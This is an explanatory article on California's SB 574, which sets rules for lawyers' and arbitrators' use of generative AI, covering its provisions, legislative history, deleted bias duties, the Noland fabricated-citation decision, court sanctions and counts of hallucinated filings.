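# California's SB 574 on the use of generative AI by lawyers and arbitrators

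## What SB 574 is and the rules it adds to

Senate Bill 574 (SB 574) is a California law on how lawyers and arbitrators may use generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. Senator Tom Umberg, who chairs the state Senate's Judiciary Committee, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 because the text sets no start date, and California bills signed in one year normally take effect on the first day of the next. Maxwell (2026), in *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE*, lists it among the laws taking effect at the new year.

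By early 2026 lawyers routinely used such tools to draft letters, summarize evidence and speed up research, according to the Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass senate, head to assembly*. They may go on doing so. The enacted text, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, contains these main rules:

- An attorney may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI.
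- An attorney may not enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access to it is limited to the attorney and to authorized people who must keep it confidential.
- An attorney who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material the attorney uses.
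- An attorney must disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents submitted to it, and must consider disclosing it in content for the public.
- No paper filed in any court may contain a citation that an attorney responsible for the paper has not personally verified, whether or not AI supplied it.
- An arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision-making process to a generative AI tool.
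- An arbitrator may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.
- The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, must publicly revisit its standard on judges' use of generative AI.

SB 574 puts most of the lawyers' duties in a new Section 6068.1 of the Business and Professions Code. It adds the rule on citations in court papers to Section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure and puts the rules for arbitrators in a new Section 1282.1 of that code. The bill also changes how the State Bar, which licenses lawyers, handles complaints against the arbitrators and mediators it certifies, but that part does not concern AI. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) follows the bill's official title in including judicial officers among the people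 it applies to, but the enacted text puts no duty on individual judges.

### Who governs California lawyers

The Legislature governs lawyers through the State Bar Act, part of the Business and Professions Code. Section 6068 of that code lists an attorney's basic duties, including never misleading a judge and keeping a client's confidences. SB 574 puts its new duties for attorneys in section 6068.1, directly after that list. Because these duties are statutory, the Legislature could create them without waiting for anyone to amend the profession's ethics code.

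That ethics code is the Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence and Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence. The State Bar drafts changes to the rules, and the Supreme Court of California decides whether to approve them. In May 2026 the State Bar's Standing Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC) proposed changes that would add specific AI obligations to the rules for the first time, as California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reported. COPRAC also publishes guidance on AI, and its governing principle is that the attorney remains fully responsible for all work product, however much of it AI produced.

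The State Bar is a public corporation within the judicial branch. *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of the bill as it stood in January 2026, explains that the State Bar licenses everyone who practices law in California and disciplines those who break the rules, and that by statute its highest priority in both jobs must be protecting the public. Discipline affects a lawyer's license and is separate from a sanction, which is a penalty a judge can impose on a lawyer for misconduct in a particular case.

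The Judicial Council, which the state constitution establishes, adopts rules for court administration, practice and procedure. It acted on AI more than a year before SB 574 became law. The Judicial Council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains two measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. Rule 10.430 required every court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. Standard 10.80 advises judges who use generative AI in deciding cases, and each of its provisions begins with "should". The Senate Judiciary Committee describes the January 2026 version of SB 574 as modeled on Standard 10.80 and on a 2025 appeals court decision about fabricated quotations, so some of the wording that now binds lawyers began as advice to judges.

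### Citations and signatures

A brief is a written argument to a court, and its citations identify the sources of the law it relies on. California courts follow precedent, so a trial judge must apply the rules of law that higher courts have set in published decisions. A lawyer who argues that the law favors a client must cite such a decision or a statute. The 2025 decision behind SB 574 is cited as *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) 114 Cal.App.5th 426. The citation gives the names of the parties, the year, and the decision's location, which is page 426 of volume 114 in the fifth series of California's official appellate reports.

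A citation lets anyone find and read the decision, so it carries weight that a lawyer's bare assertion does not. Until someone looks it up, the judge is trusting that the decision exists, is still good law and supports the lawyer's point. Judges and their staff do check citations, but if any citation might be invented, the court has to repeat the research behind every brief, and the opposing lawyer has to do the same at a client's expense.

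Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write citations to cases that do not exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Attorneys, arbitrators, judicial officers, and alternative resolution providers* (2026) explains how. In training, a model receives a piece of text with the end missing, predicts the next fragment, and adjusts its internal connections when the prediction is wrong. After enough repetitions, it can continue almost any text plausibly. When a lawyer asks for a case, the model writes a citation the same way, without looking the case up. Citations are easy to continue because they follow a pattern of two names, a year, a volume, and a page. If the training text mentioned a case often, the model usually produces the real citation; if not, it may produce a false one in the right format. False output that a model presents as fact is commonly called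 hallucination. Many products now search a database of real decisions before they write, which helps, but the model still composes the sentence about the case and can get the holding or a quotation wrong.

A fabricated citation, then, is either a reference to an authority that does not exist or a quotation that a real authority does not contain. California already had a rule that made lawyers answer for what they file. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) reproduces Section 128.7 as it stood before SB 574, in a version the Legislature had last amended in 2005. At least one attorney of record had to sign every pleading, petition, written notice of motion or similar paper; a party without a lawyer signed instead. By presenting the paper to the court, whether by signing it, filing it or later arguing from it, that person certified four things, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry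 that was reasonable under the circumstances:

- The paper did not have an improper main purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal contentions had the support of existing law, or of a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- Its factual allegations had evidence behind them, or were likely to after further investigation if the paper identified them as such.
- Its denials of fact were warranted on the evidence, or rested reasonably on a lack of information.

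A judge who found a violation could sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party, after notice and a chance to respond. The sanction might be an order to do something, a penalty payable to the court or, on the other side's motion, that side's legal fees. It could be no more than was enough to deter a repetition. Under a safe harbor, an opponent who wanted sanctions had to serve the motion and then wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdrew or corrected the paper in that time, the motion could not go forward. The same 21 days applied when the judge raised the problem. The section did not cover discovery papers, which are the requests and responses by which parties obtain evidence from each other.

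SB 574 keeps all of this and adds the sentence on citations, which makes an unchecked citation a violation in itself. The old certification covered contentions and did not mention citations. In many cases, a lawyer who built an argument on an invented case would have violated it anyway by failing to make a reasonable inquiry into the law. But a lawyer could cite an invented case for a sound proposition of law, and the contention would still be warranted by existing law. A lawyer could also argue that relying on a colleague's research, or on a reputable research service, was inquiry enough. Courts had other grounds for acting against such a lawyer, including the duty not to mislead a judge.

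### Arbitration

Arbitration is a private alternative to trial. The parties agree that an arbitrator will decide their dispute instead of a judge, often in a contract they sign long before the dispute arises. The California Arbitration Act makes such agreements enforceable, with some exceptions. A neutral arbitrator is one chosen jointly by the parties or by the arbitrators each side has named. If they cannot agree, a court appoints one. The person selected must disclose anything that could reasonably raise doubt about their impartiality.

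A court can confirm an arbitrator's decision, called the award, but can set it aside only on narrow grounds. The losing party therefore has little chance of getting a judge to reconsider the arbitrator's reasoning, so it matters who or what did that reasoning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the American Arbitration Association already offers an AI tool that generates decisions in some construction disputes. Duties written for attorneys would not have covered all arbitrators, because an arbitrator need not be a lawyer, and Section 128.7 governs papers that lawyers and parties present to courts. The bill therefore addresses arbitrators separately, in Section 1282.1.

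### What counts as generative AI

All three sections share a definition of generative AI. It covers an AI system that "can generate derived synthetic content" resembling, in its structure and features, the data used to train the system. Writing, pictures, sound and video all count as content. The Legislature took the wording almost unchanged from AB 2013, a 2024 law. SB 574 does not define "artificial intelligence" itself.

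The word "can" makes the definition depend on what a system is able to do, regardless of how a lawyer uses it. A lawyer who has a chatbot alphabetize a list of witnesses has therefore used generative AI.

The Judicial Council had considered and rejected the existing statutory definitions in 2025. A task force report in the council's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), a packet of committee papers, called them a poor fit because they came from laws regulating AI providers and used terms that might confuse laypeople. The criticism applies only partly to SB 574. The bill leaves out the definition of artificial intelligence, which contains the report's example of a confusing phrase, but a lawyer who can see what a product writes still usually can't know what its training data looked like. The council's own definition covers systems that respond to a user's input with new content that is "not pre-programmed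 or explicitly retrieved but synthesized". Judges and court staff therefore work under a different definition from lawyers, although the two should give the same answer for most tools.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a clear example of generative AI. It learned from a vast amount of text and produces similar text.

A legal research service that writes summaries also falls within the definition, even if it works from real decisions, because the summary is new text composed by a model. The statute has no exception for specialist products or for those that consult a database first. The model policy for courts attached to the Judicial Council's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) lists two such services, Westlaw Precision and Lexis+ AI, alongside ChatGPT. That policy applies to courts and rests on an earlier definition, so it does not settle what SB 574 means. Still, a lawyer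 would have a hard time explaining why a product that counts as generative AI under the court policy does not count under SB 574.

Whether a spell-checker counts as generative AI depends on how it works. One that compares each word with a stored dictionary generates nothing, so it is outside the definition. One that uses a language model to rewrite a clumsy sentence is probably inside it, and the council's model policy lists Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, as generative AI. The definition is less clear for tools that use a trained model only to choose the most likely correction for a misspelled word. It is arguable whether one suggested word amounts to "derived synthetic content," and the text sets no minimum amount.

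A keyword search falls outside SB 574's definition of generative AI because it finds existing documents and shows them as written, even if machine learning ranks the results. But few search pages now contain only a search. The Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the "AI Overview" in Google search as an optional generative feature of an otherwise non-AI application. SB 574 has no rule on whether the "system" is the whole product or the single feature. Santa Barbara's approach seems more workable for lawyers too, since otherwise an ordinary search would become a use of generative AI as soon as the vendor added a chatbot to the page.

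## From the Senate vote to the signed law

When Umberg introduced SB 574 on 20 February 2025, it proposed a nonsubstantive change to a law on University of California contracting, as placeholder bills often do. On 24 March, he amended it into a housing bill that would have sped up approval of single-family homes of 1,600 square feet or less. On 5 January 2026, he replaced the housing text with rules on AI.

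A new California bill normally waits about a month before a committee can act on it, but SB 574 had already completed that wait in 2025, so reusing it for the AI text saved time. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the new text eight days after it appeared and passed it 13-0 on 13 January. The Appropriations Committee, which looks at cost, passed it 7-0 on 22 January. The full Senate passed it 39-0 on 29 January, with one senator not voting. The official history and LegiScan's *CA SB574* (2026), a separate record of the roll calls, agree on that date, though some reports give 30 January or February.

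### Changes in the Assembly

The Assembly then took no action on the bill until 18 June. On 22 June, Umberg amended it to define a "public" AI system and create a process for complaints against certified arbitrators and mediators. His amendments also required judges to disclose AI use, but the Assembly soon removed that requirement. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 12-0 on 30 June, and the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee passed it 15-0 the next day. Because deadlines were so close, the Judiciary Committee negotiated its amendments but left the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee to adopt them.

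Those amendments, printed on 2 July, made the biggest changes for lawyers. They added the ban on delegating the practice of law to AI and the duty to tell the court about AI use. They also replaced the definition of a "public" system with a test of who can see what the lawyer enters. Two changes that Umberg had accepted were not added to the text in the form the Assembly Judiciary Committee described. One would have required the filing attorney to certify that they, or an attorney they supervised, had read every case cited. The other would have required the Judicial Council to review its standard on judges' use of AI every two years, but the law sets no interval.

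Legislative staff had marked the bill as having no fiscal effect, so it was on its way to a floor vote on 3 August when the Assembly sent it to its Appropriations Committee. The committee put it on the suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs that members decide on together, and passed it 11-0 on 13 August, with four members not voting. That day's amendments deleted both duties concerning bias, removed the words "read and" from the rule on personally verifying citations, and cut the arbitrators' section to two prohibitions.

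The last amendments, on 21 August, affected only the complaint process. Before making them, the Assembly voted 55-17 to suspend one of its procedural rules, and those 17 are the only "no" votes in the bill's history. On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill 75-0, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39-0. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* called the bill the first legislation of its kind in the country. Newsom signed it on 30 September, his last day to decide, according to Captain Compliance's *California Passes SB 574*.

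The table compares the text of 29 January with the chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces.

| Duty | What the Senate passed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys: delegation | No rule | No delegating the practice of law to generative AI |
| Attorneys: nonpublic information | Keep it out of any "public" AI system, a term left undefined | Keep it out of any AI system unless access is limited to the attorney and authorized people bound to confidentiality |
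| Attorneys: checking output | Reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material others prepared for the attorney | Reasonable steps to verify AI output, including all case and statutory citations |
| Attorneys: correcting errors | Reasonable steps to correct errors in material used | Same |
| Attorneys: discrimination | Ensure that AI use does not unlawfully discriminate or disparately impact people | Deleted |
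| Attorneys: biased content | Reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content | Deleted |
| Attorneys: telling the court | No rule | Disclose AI use for all documents submitted |
| Attorneys: content for the public | Consider disclosing AI use | Same |
| Court papers: citations | The responsible attorney must have personally read and verified each one | An attorney responsible must have personally verified each one |
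| Arbitrators: delegation | No delegating any part of the decision-making process, plus further sentences on independent analysis and on tasks that could influence a decision | No delegating any part of the decision-making process |
| Arbitrators: AI information from outside the record | Tell the parties first and, as far as practical, let them comment | Same |
| Arbitrators: sources | Do not assume that sources exist or are described accurately if the AI tool cannot cite them verifiably | Deleted |
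| Arbitrators: the award | Take responsibility for all of it | Deleted |
| Judicial Council | No rule | Publicly revisit Standard 10.80 and revise it as necessary |

The enacted text also states that the new sections do not reduce attorneys' or arbitrators' existing duties of competence and diligence. The Senate's text had no such sentence.

Official summaries are unreliable on these changes. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 21 August text still said the bill would keep biased, offensive or harmful content out of court papers, eight days after that duty was removed. The Senate's analysis for the final vote still described the bill as requiring attorneys to personally read every citation and judges to disclose their use of AI. California courts sometimes consult such analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so a lawyer may one day quote these passages to a judge. They should carry little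 weight, because they describe language the Legislature had removed.

### Purpose, supporters and cost

Umberg's written case for the bill barely changed between January and August. In his statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), he argued that AI is now in every industry and improving fast but is "far from perfect", and that high-stakes fields such as law call for caution. He presented the bill as protection for people who receive legal services. After the final vote he was more concrete, telling Reuters on 1 September that lawyers still "submit materials that have hallucinations or have some other anomaly", according to Captain Compliance. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026), published the day before the Senate vote, had already described the bill as a crackdown on attorneys who cite nonexistent cases because they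 relied on chatbots.

Neither statement explains why lawyers needed a new statute, since they already owed their clients competence and the courts honesty. The Assembly Judiciary Committee observed that false citations kept appearing even though the State Bar and the Judicial Council had adopted rules and were still refining them. Umberg therefore contended that the guidance should be in statute. His argument depends on the assumption that lawyers who ignored the earlier rules will notice this one. A statute may at least be harder to overlook than committee guidance, and it gives judges a specific provision to enforce.

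Three organizations supported the bill. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, was the only supporter in January. By the end of June, it had been joined by SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness. Only Oakland Privacy's reasons appear in the committee analyses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the group called the bill "modest baseline standards" for a growing set of problems with unclear remedies. The group was mainly concerned with the personal details of plaintiffs, defendants and witnesses. It argued that a client's consent should not be enough, because people involved in a lawsuit are under some pressure to agree.

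No bar association or other lawyers' group appears on the list of supporters. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opposition in January, but by late August five organizations opposed the bill, including the American Arbitration Association. The analyses quote only that association's objections, which concerned arbitration and mediation, and nobody on the written record argued against the duties the bill places on attorneys.

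The main warning about those duties came from the Senate Committee on Appropriations. In *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the committee said the bill might lead to additional court filings, such as motions against attorneys for prohibited use of AI, disputes over evidence and sanctions proceedings. It estimated the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, so ten extra days across the state would cost about $105,000, but it did not predict how many extra days there would be. Because the state does not fund its trial courts by workload, extra motions could also mean longer waits for everyone else. The committee also listed costs for public agencies that employ attorneys, including the state Department of Justice, which would have to litigate such motions and make sure their own lawyers complied.

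In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee raised the same concern about sanctions and added a concern about the work of processing AI disclosures. It thought the definition of generative AI probably covered features built into legal research platforms, which would increase the number of disclosures. It also estimated that handling complaints about arbitrators and mediators would probably cost the State Bar more than $150,000 a year, though the estimate included a certification program that the law already required.

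The warning about motions is plausible, but neither committee had data to support it. A lawyer who finds an unchecked citation in an opponent's brief now has a specific rule to invoke, and some will use it tactically. Section 128.7 discourages this through its 21-day safe harbor and by allowing sanctions against anyone who brings a sanctions motion mainly to harass. The committees also left out possible savings, since the court and the other side do not have to investigate false citations that a lawyer catches before filing.

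### The deleted duties on bias

The text that the Senate passed required attorneys to ensure that the use of AI "does not unlawfully discriminate against or disparately impact individuals or communities". A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group than on others. The clause listed 19 characteristics, from age and ancestry to political affiliation and socioeconomic status, plus any other classification that federal or state law protects. A separate clause required attorneys to take reasonable steps to remove "biased, offensive, or harmful content" from any AI material they used.

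Both came almost word for word from the Judicial Council's Standard 10.80 for judges. They make sense there because a judge owes fairness to both sides, and a stereotype in an AI-drafted ruling could decide who wins. The standard is also only advisory, whereas SB 574 would have made the same words binding on lawyers, whose job is different.

Much legitimate legal work burdens somebody, because a lawyer represents one side. Suppose a landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft eviction papers. The tenants who receive them will be poorer than average, so the work has a disparate impact by socioeconomic status even if every eviction is lawful. Whether the lawyer would have broken the rule depends on whether "unlawfully" applied only to "discriminate" or also to "disparately impact", and the grammar allows either reading. If it applied to both, the clause mostly repeated existing law and added the threat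 of professional discipline. If it applied only to "discriminate", the clause created a broad new liability.

The clause on content had a similar problem. In a harassment case, the offensive messages are the evidence, and a lawyer who removed them from an AI-written summary would be misrepresenting what happened. "Biased" is just as hard to apply to a brief, which is meant to be one-sided. The July amendments made this worse by extending the clause from AI material "used" to all AI "outputs", which included drafts the lawyer had thrown away. Both clauses were vague, even though a lawyer could lose their license for breaching them.

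There was still a case for keeping some version of these duties. A language model learns from text that contains prejudice and can reproduce it in ways that are hard to see. Lawyers can look up a false citation, but they have no database to check whether a summary made one witness sound less credible because of an accent. Clients rarely see such drafts and would not know to complain. The danger is clearest when a firm uses AI to choose among people, such as which callers to take on as clients or which applicants to interview. A clause limited to those uses would have avoided the eviction problem without restricting advocacy.

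The Legislature did not publish a reason for cutting the duties instead of narrowing them. The amendments that the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed in June left both in place. The Assembly Appropriations Committee described both on 5 August without criticizing either, and eight days later passed the amendments that removed them. The floor analyses do not mention the deletion. One possible explanation is that the duties were vague. Another is cost, since the deletion came from a fiscal committee and the Senate's fiscal analysis had listed compliance with the nondiscrimination rule as an expense for public agencies. The cuts may also have been part of a general effort to shorten the bill, since the same amendments removed several sentences about arbitrators that the Privacy Committee had found repetitive.

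Deleting the duties did not make discrimination by AI lawful. JD Supra's *California Senate Passes SB 574 to Regulate Lawyers’ Use of AI* had read the Senate's text as confirming that existing obligations, fairness among them, still apply when lawyers use AI, and those obligations remain:

- Rule 8.4.1 of the Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers to discriminate unlawfully when they represent clients, turn them away or run a firm.
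- The Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses, including law firms, to serve the public without discrimination.
- The Fair Employment and Housing Act covers hiring, and it can reach a screening tool that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended that.

These laws apply whether a person or a program does the sorting, but they leave gaps. A claim under the Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so a client-intake tool that unintentionally turns away more callers from one group may not violate it. None of the three laws requires a lawyer to look for bias in AI-written text before using it. Section 6068.1 requires an attorney to take reasonable steps to correct a biased statement only if the bias makes it wrong. If every sentence of an AI summary is accurate but the summary is slanted by what it leaves out, only the general duty of competence applies.

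## How often false citations reach courts

False citations were already reaching courts when Umberg wrote SB 574. By late November 2026, a French researcher had found 2,334 cases worldwide in which someone, usually a person without a lawyer, had submitted hallucinated material to a court. But nobody knows what share of court papers contain a false citation, and some kinds are much harder to spot than others.

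### Four kinds of faulty citation

A citation to a court decision can go wrong in four main ways:

- The case does not exist.
- The case exists, but it does not contain the words that the brief quotes from it.
- The case exists, but it does not support the point for which the brief cites it.
- The case exists and supports the point, but the reference is wrong, for example in the page number or the name of the court.

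Fabricated citations include nonexistent cases and invented quotations, but not misdescribed cases or wrong page numbers, which are mistakes lawyers made long before they used chatbots.

A nonexistent case is the easiest error to catch with verification tools, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a free tool that opens the case matching a citation, if one exists. The tool cannot determine whether the case supports the lawyer's point, as Hicks (2026) explains for the project in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so someone has to read the case. An invented quotation is easier to expose than a misdescribed case, because a reader can search the opinion for the exact words.

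A real case cited with the wrong volume or page can look invented. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the public database behind the figure of 2,334, lists the case of a Hawaii lawyer who cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan" with a volume and page in the state's official reports. That page held a different case. A typing error could have explained the mismatch, so the court also had to establish that no Hawaii case had that name. It fined the lawyer $100.

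The same database includes a wrong reference that AI did produce. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a federal case in Northern California, an expert who used the chatbot Claude cited a real article under a false title and attribution. The judge struck part of the brief and considered the error when assessing the expert's credibility.

*A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type in the database up to mid-December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. The mix may be changing. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). These are worse for a judge than a case that cannot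 be found, because the citation leads to a real decision and the judge is more likely to trust it.

### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

The decision behind SB 574 is *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued two property owners over unpaid wages and commissions, and the trial judge ruled against her without a trial. The California Court of Appeal upheld that ruling on 12 September 2025. The court wrote that it would not normally have published such a routine decision, but it published this one as a warning because no California court had yet dealt with fake legal authority created by AI.

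Noland's opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, and 21 of them were fabrications. The reply brief had many more. Most of the cases were real, but many did not support the points for which the brief cited them, and a few did not exist. The court's examples include these:

| Fault | What the brief claimed | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual* (2020) imposed sanctions for baseless claims of personal hardship | The case appears to be a fabrication |
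| Invented quotation | *Heckert v. MacDonald* (1989) condemned "frivolous litigation tactics" | The words "frivolous" and "tactics" do not appear in the opinion |
| Misdescribed case | *Peake v. Underwood* (2014) called it frivolous to file a second motion to end a case without new facts or law | The opinion does not discuss second motions of that kind |

Some citations attached invented quotations to cases that didn't discuss the subject. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* (2011) as explaining the purpose of a rule on summary judgment, the procedure that had ended Noland's case. *Schimmel* contains no such passage and never mentions summary judgment.

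Noland's lawyer told the court that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run them through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. He accepted responsibility, said he had not known that AI often invents legal sources, and asked to correct the briefs instead of paying a penalty. He also argued that the errors were isolated and that his legal arguments were sound.

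The court accepted that the lawyer had not meant to deceive anyone, but did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Newspapers had covered the problem since 2023, and the State Bar had warned lawyers in November of that year that AI output may be false. The errors also ran through both briefs. It was his job, not the court's, to find any real cases that supported his arguments, and the court had found those arguments meritless anyway.

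The court could have struck the brief or dismissed the appeal, but it decided the appeal on its merits because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done and the defendants had already answered her arguments. It then sanctioned the lawyer because the appeal was frivolous, which Section 907 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows an appellate court to penalize, and because the briefs unreasonably violated the Rules of Court, which require a brief to support each point with authority where possible. The opinion also cited Section 128.7, but the sanction did not depend on it. This matters for SB 574 because an appellate court that imposes sanctions under Section 907 or the Rules of Court does not have to give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the paper.

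The penalty was $10,000, payable to the court. In 2013 another appellate court had said that recent penalties for frivolous appeals ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, based mostly on the court's cost of processing such an appeal. The *Noland* court assumed that costs had risen since then, but called its figure "conservative" because the lawyer had acted unintentionally and shown remorse. It also ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and sent another to the State Bar.

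The court denied the defendants' request for legal fees for two reasons. Their lawyers had not alerted it to the fake citations and apparently learned of them only when the court ordered Noland's lawyer to explain himself, and they had not submitted a sworn statement of their fees. WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, describes this as a new risk for lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fakes. That is fair as to fees, but the court did not hold that lawyers have a duty to detect fake citations, and the missing statement would have been a problem for the defendants anyway. An opposing lawyer who may seek fees has reason to check citations early and record the time it takes.

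SB 574 took its rule on citations from the opening pages of the *Noland* opinion. The court wrote that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". The bill changed "should" to "shall", and the August amendments removed "read and". The duty to read remains in California law because the opinion separately refers to "a fundamental duty of attorneys to read the legal authorities they cite". A lawyer who verified a citation without reading the case might therefore comply with the bill's citation rule but still breach the duty described in *Noland*.

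### How penalties vary

In November 2025, another district of the California Court of Appeal drew on *Noland* in *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, an order about a different lawyer's briefs. The court had required him to explain why it should not sanction him for "relying on fabricated legal authority", a phrase it took from *Noland*. It cited Section 128.7 alongside the Rules of Court.

Federal judges have used their own sanctioning powers differently. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings by a California lawyer. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 toward the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The sum was similar to the one in *Noland*, but it went to the opponents, and removal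 from the case was probably the heavier penalty for the lawyer.

Charlotin's database records a lenient outcome in *Gjovik v. Apple*, also in the federal court for Northern California. In May 2025, the judge warned a litigant without a lawyer for filing fabricated citations but imposed no sanction.

Cases in the database suggest several reasons for these differences. Judges tend to be more lenient with people who admit the mistake at once. In a Florida case, two lawyers withdrew a fake citation without explanation and disclosed their use of AI only when the court ordered them to. The court fined them $1,500 and made them pay the other side's related legal fees and take a course on AI ethics. Judges also consider how much the fake authority mattered. A federal judge in Mississippi dismissed part of a self-represented woman's case partly because the invented decisions were central to her argument.

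SB 574 is unlikely to make penalties more uniform. It makes an unverified citation a violation of Section 128.7 but does not set an amount, so judges will still have to decide what penalty is enough to deter repetition.

### Bad citations without a finding of AI

Two appellate decisions from 14 August 2026 involved similar faults, though neither court blamed AI. Both came from outside California, so SB 574 would not have applied, but they are relevant to the bill's coverage of every citation, whether or not AI produced it.

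In the Fifth Circuit case *Guerra Quezada v. United States* (2026), an uncle and nephew born in Mexico claimed to be US citizens. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* reports that one quotation in their briefs, supposedly from a 1922 Supreme Court case, was in neither that case nor any other opinion the court could find. The briefs also attributed a Seventh Circuit decision to the Fourth Circuit, and a line from a dissent in one case to the majority opinion in another. The court called the case citations "systematically defective".

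The court warned the lawyer but did not impose sanctions. It held that the two men had forfeited their due process claims because the lawyer's briefs cited no evidence in the record and their legal citations were so poor. The opinion does not mention AI.

In *Boettcher v. Boettcher*, a family law case, the Arizona Court of Appeals found that a brief attributed a quotation to two cases, neither of which contained it. The same party had also used the quotation in the lower court. The judge struck "the apparently false quotation" but imposed no penalty, because the court had found no other citation problems and the opposing lawyer had raised none.

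The opinion quoted a July ruling in which the same court called citing a hallucinated case sanctionable. Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals* reported that a self-represented man in the earlier case made eight citations in his opening brief, six of them deficient. Some gave the wrong pages, some credited cases with rules or facts they did not contain, and two cited cases that did not exist. He readily admitted using AI. According to News From The States, the court made him pay only the legal fees his opponent incurred in dealing with the false citations.

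A judge who reads a brief like the one in *Boettcher* usually can't tell whether a model invented the quotation or a person copied it from bad notes. A rule that applied only to AI errors would require the judge to find out, and would give the lawyer a reason to be vague about where the error came from. SB 574's sentence on citations avoids this, since the judge only has to determine whether a responsible attorney verified the citation. But the rule also covers careless errors made without AI, which may not need a new law.

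### What the database counts

Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in law. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited 1,641 in July 2026, and ComplexDiscovery found nearly 2,000 on 27 August. Robert (2026) reported 2,334 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November.

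Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. A decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing way, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, counted 1,492 American cases out of 2,184 in October.

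Most entries involve people representing themselves. In November, Hicks put the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, a little over a third of the total. SB 574's new duties apply to attorneys, so they would not cover most of the people in the database even if every case had arisen in California. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reported that in February the Fifth Circuit took a narrower count from the same source and found 239 cases involving American lawyers.

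Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed the American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and traced 56% of them to the plaintiff's side and 31% to the defense. Half of the cases where the tool was identified involved some version of ChatGPT. These figures don't show which side is more careless or which tool is worse, because the database does not record how many lawyers used each tool without incident.

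For the same reason, the total is not a rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, still uses it to estimate one. The report divides 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by the more than 955 US entries then in the database, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases.

That number is too low to use as an estimate of risk. It counts only errors that someone caught and a court wrote about, as Clio partly acknowledges. Lawyers can easily miss these errors. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers answered a brief that contained 21 invented quotations and apparently noticed none. A misdescribed case is even less likely to be caught than an invented one. The 40 million cases also include those in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a brief with legal citations. A useful rate would compare false citations with all the citations in papers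 that lawyers wrote with AI, but no court collects that figure.

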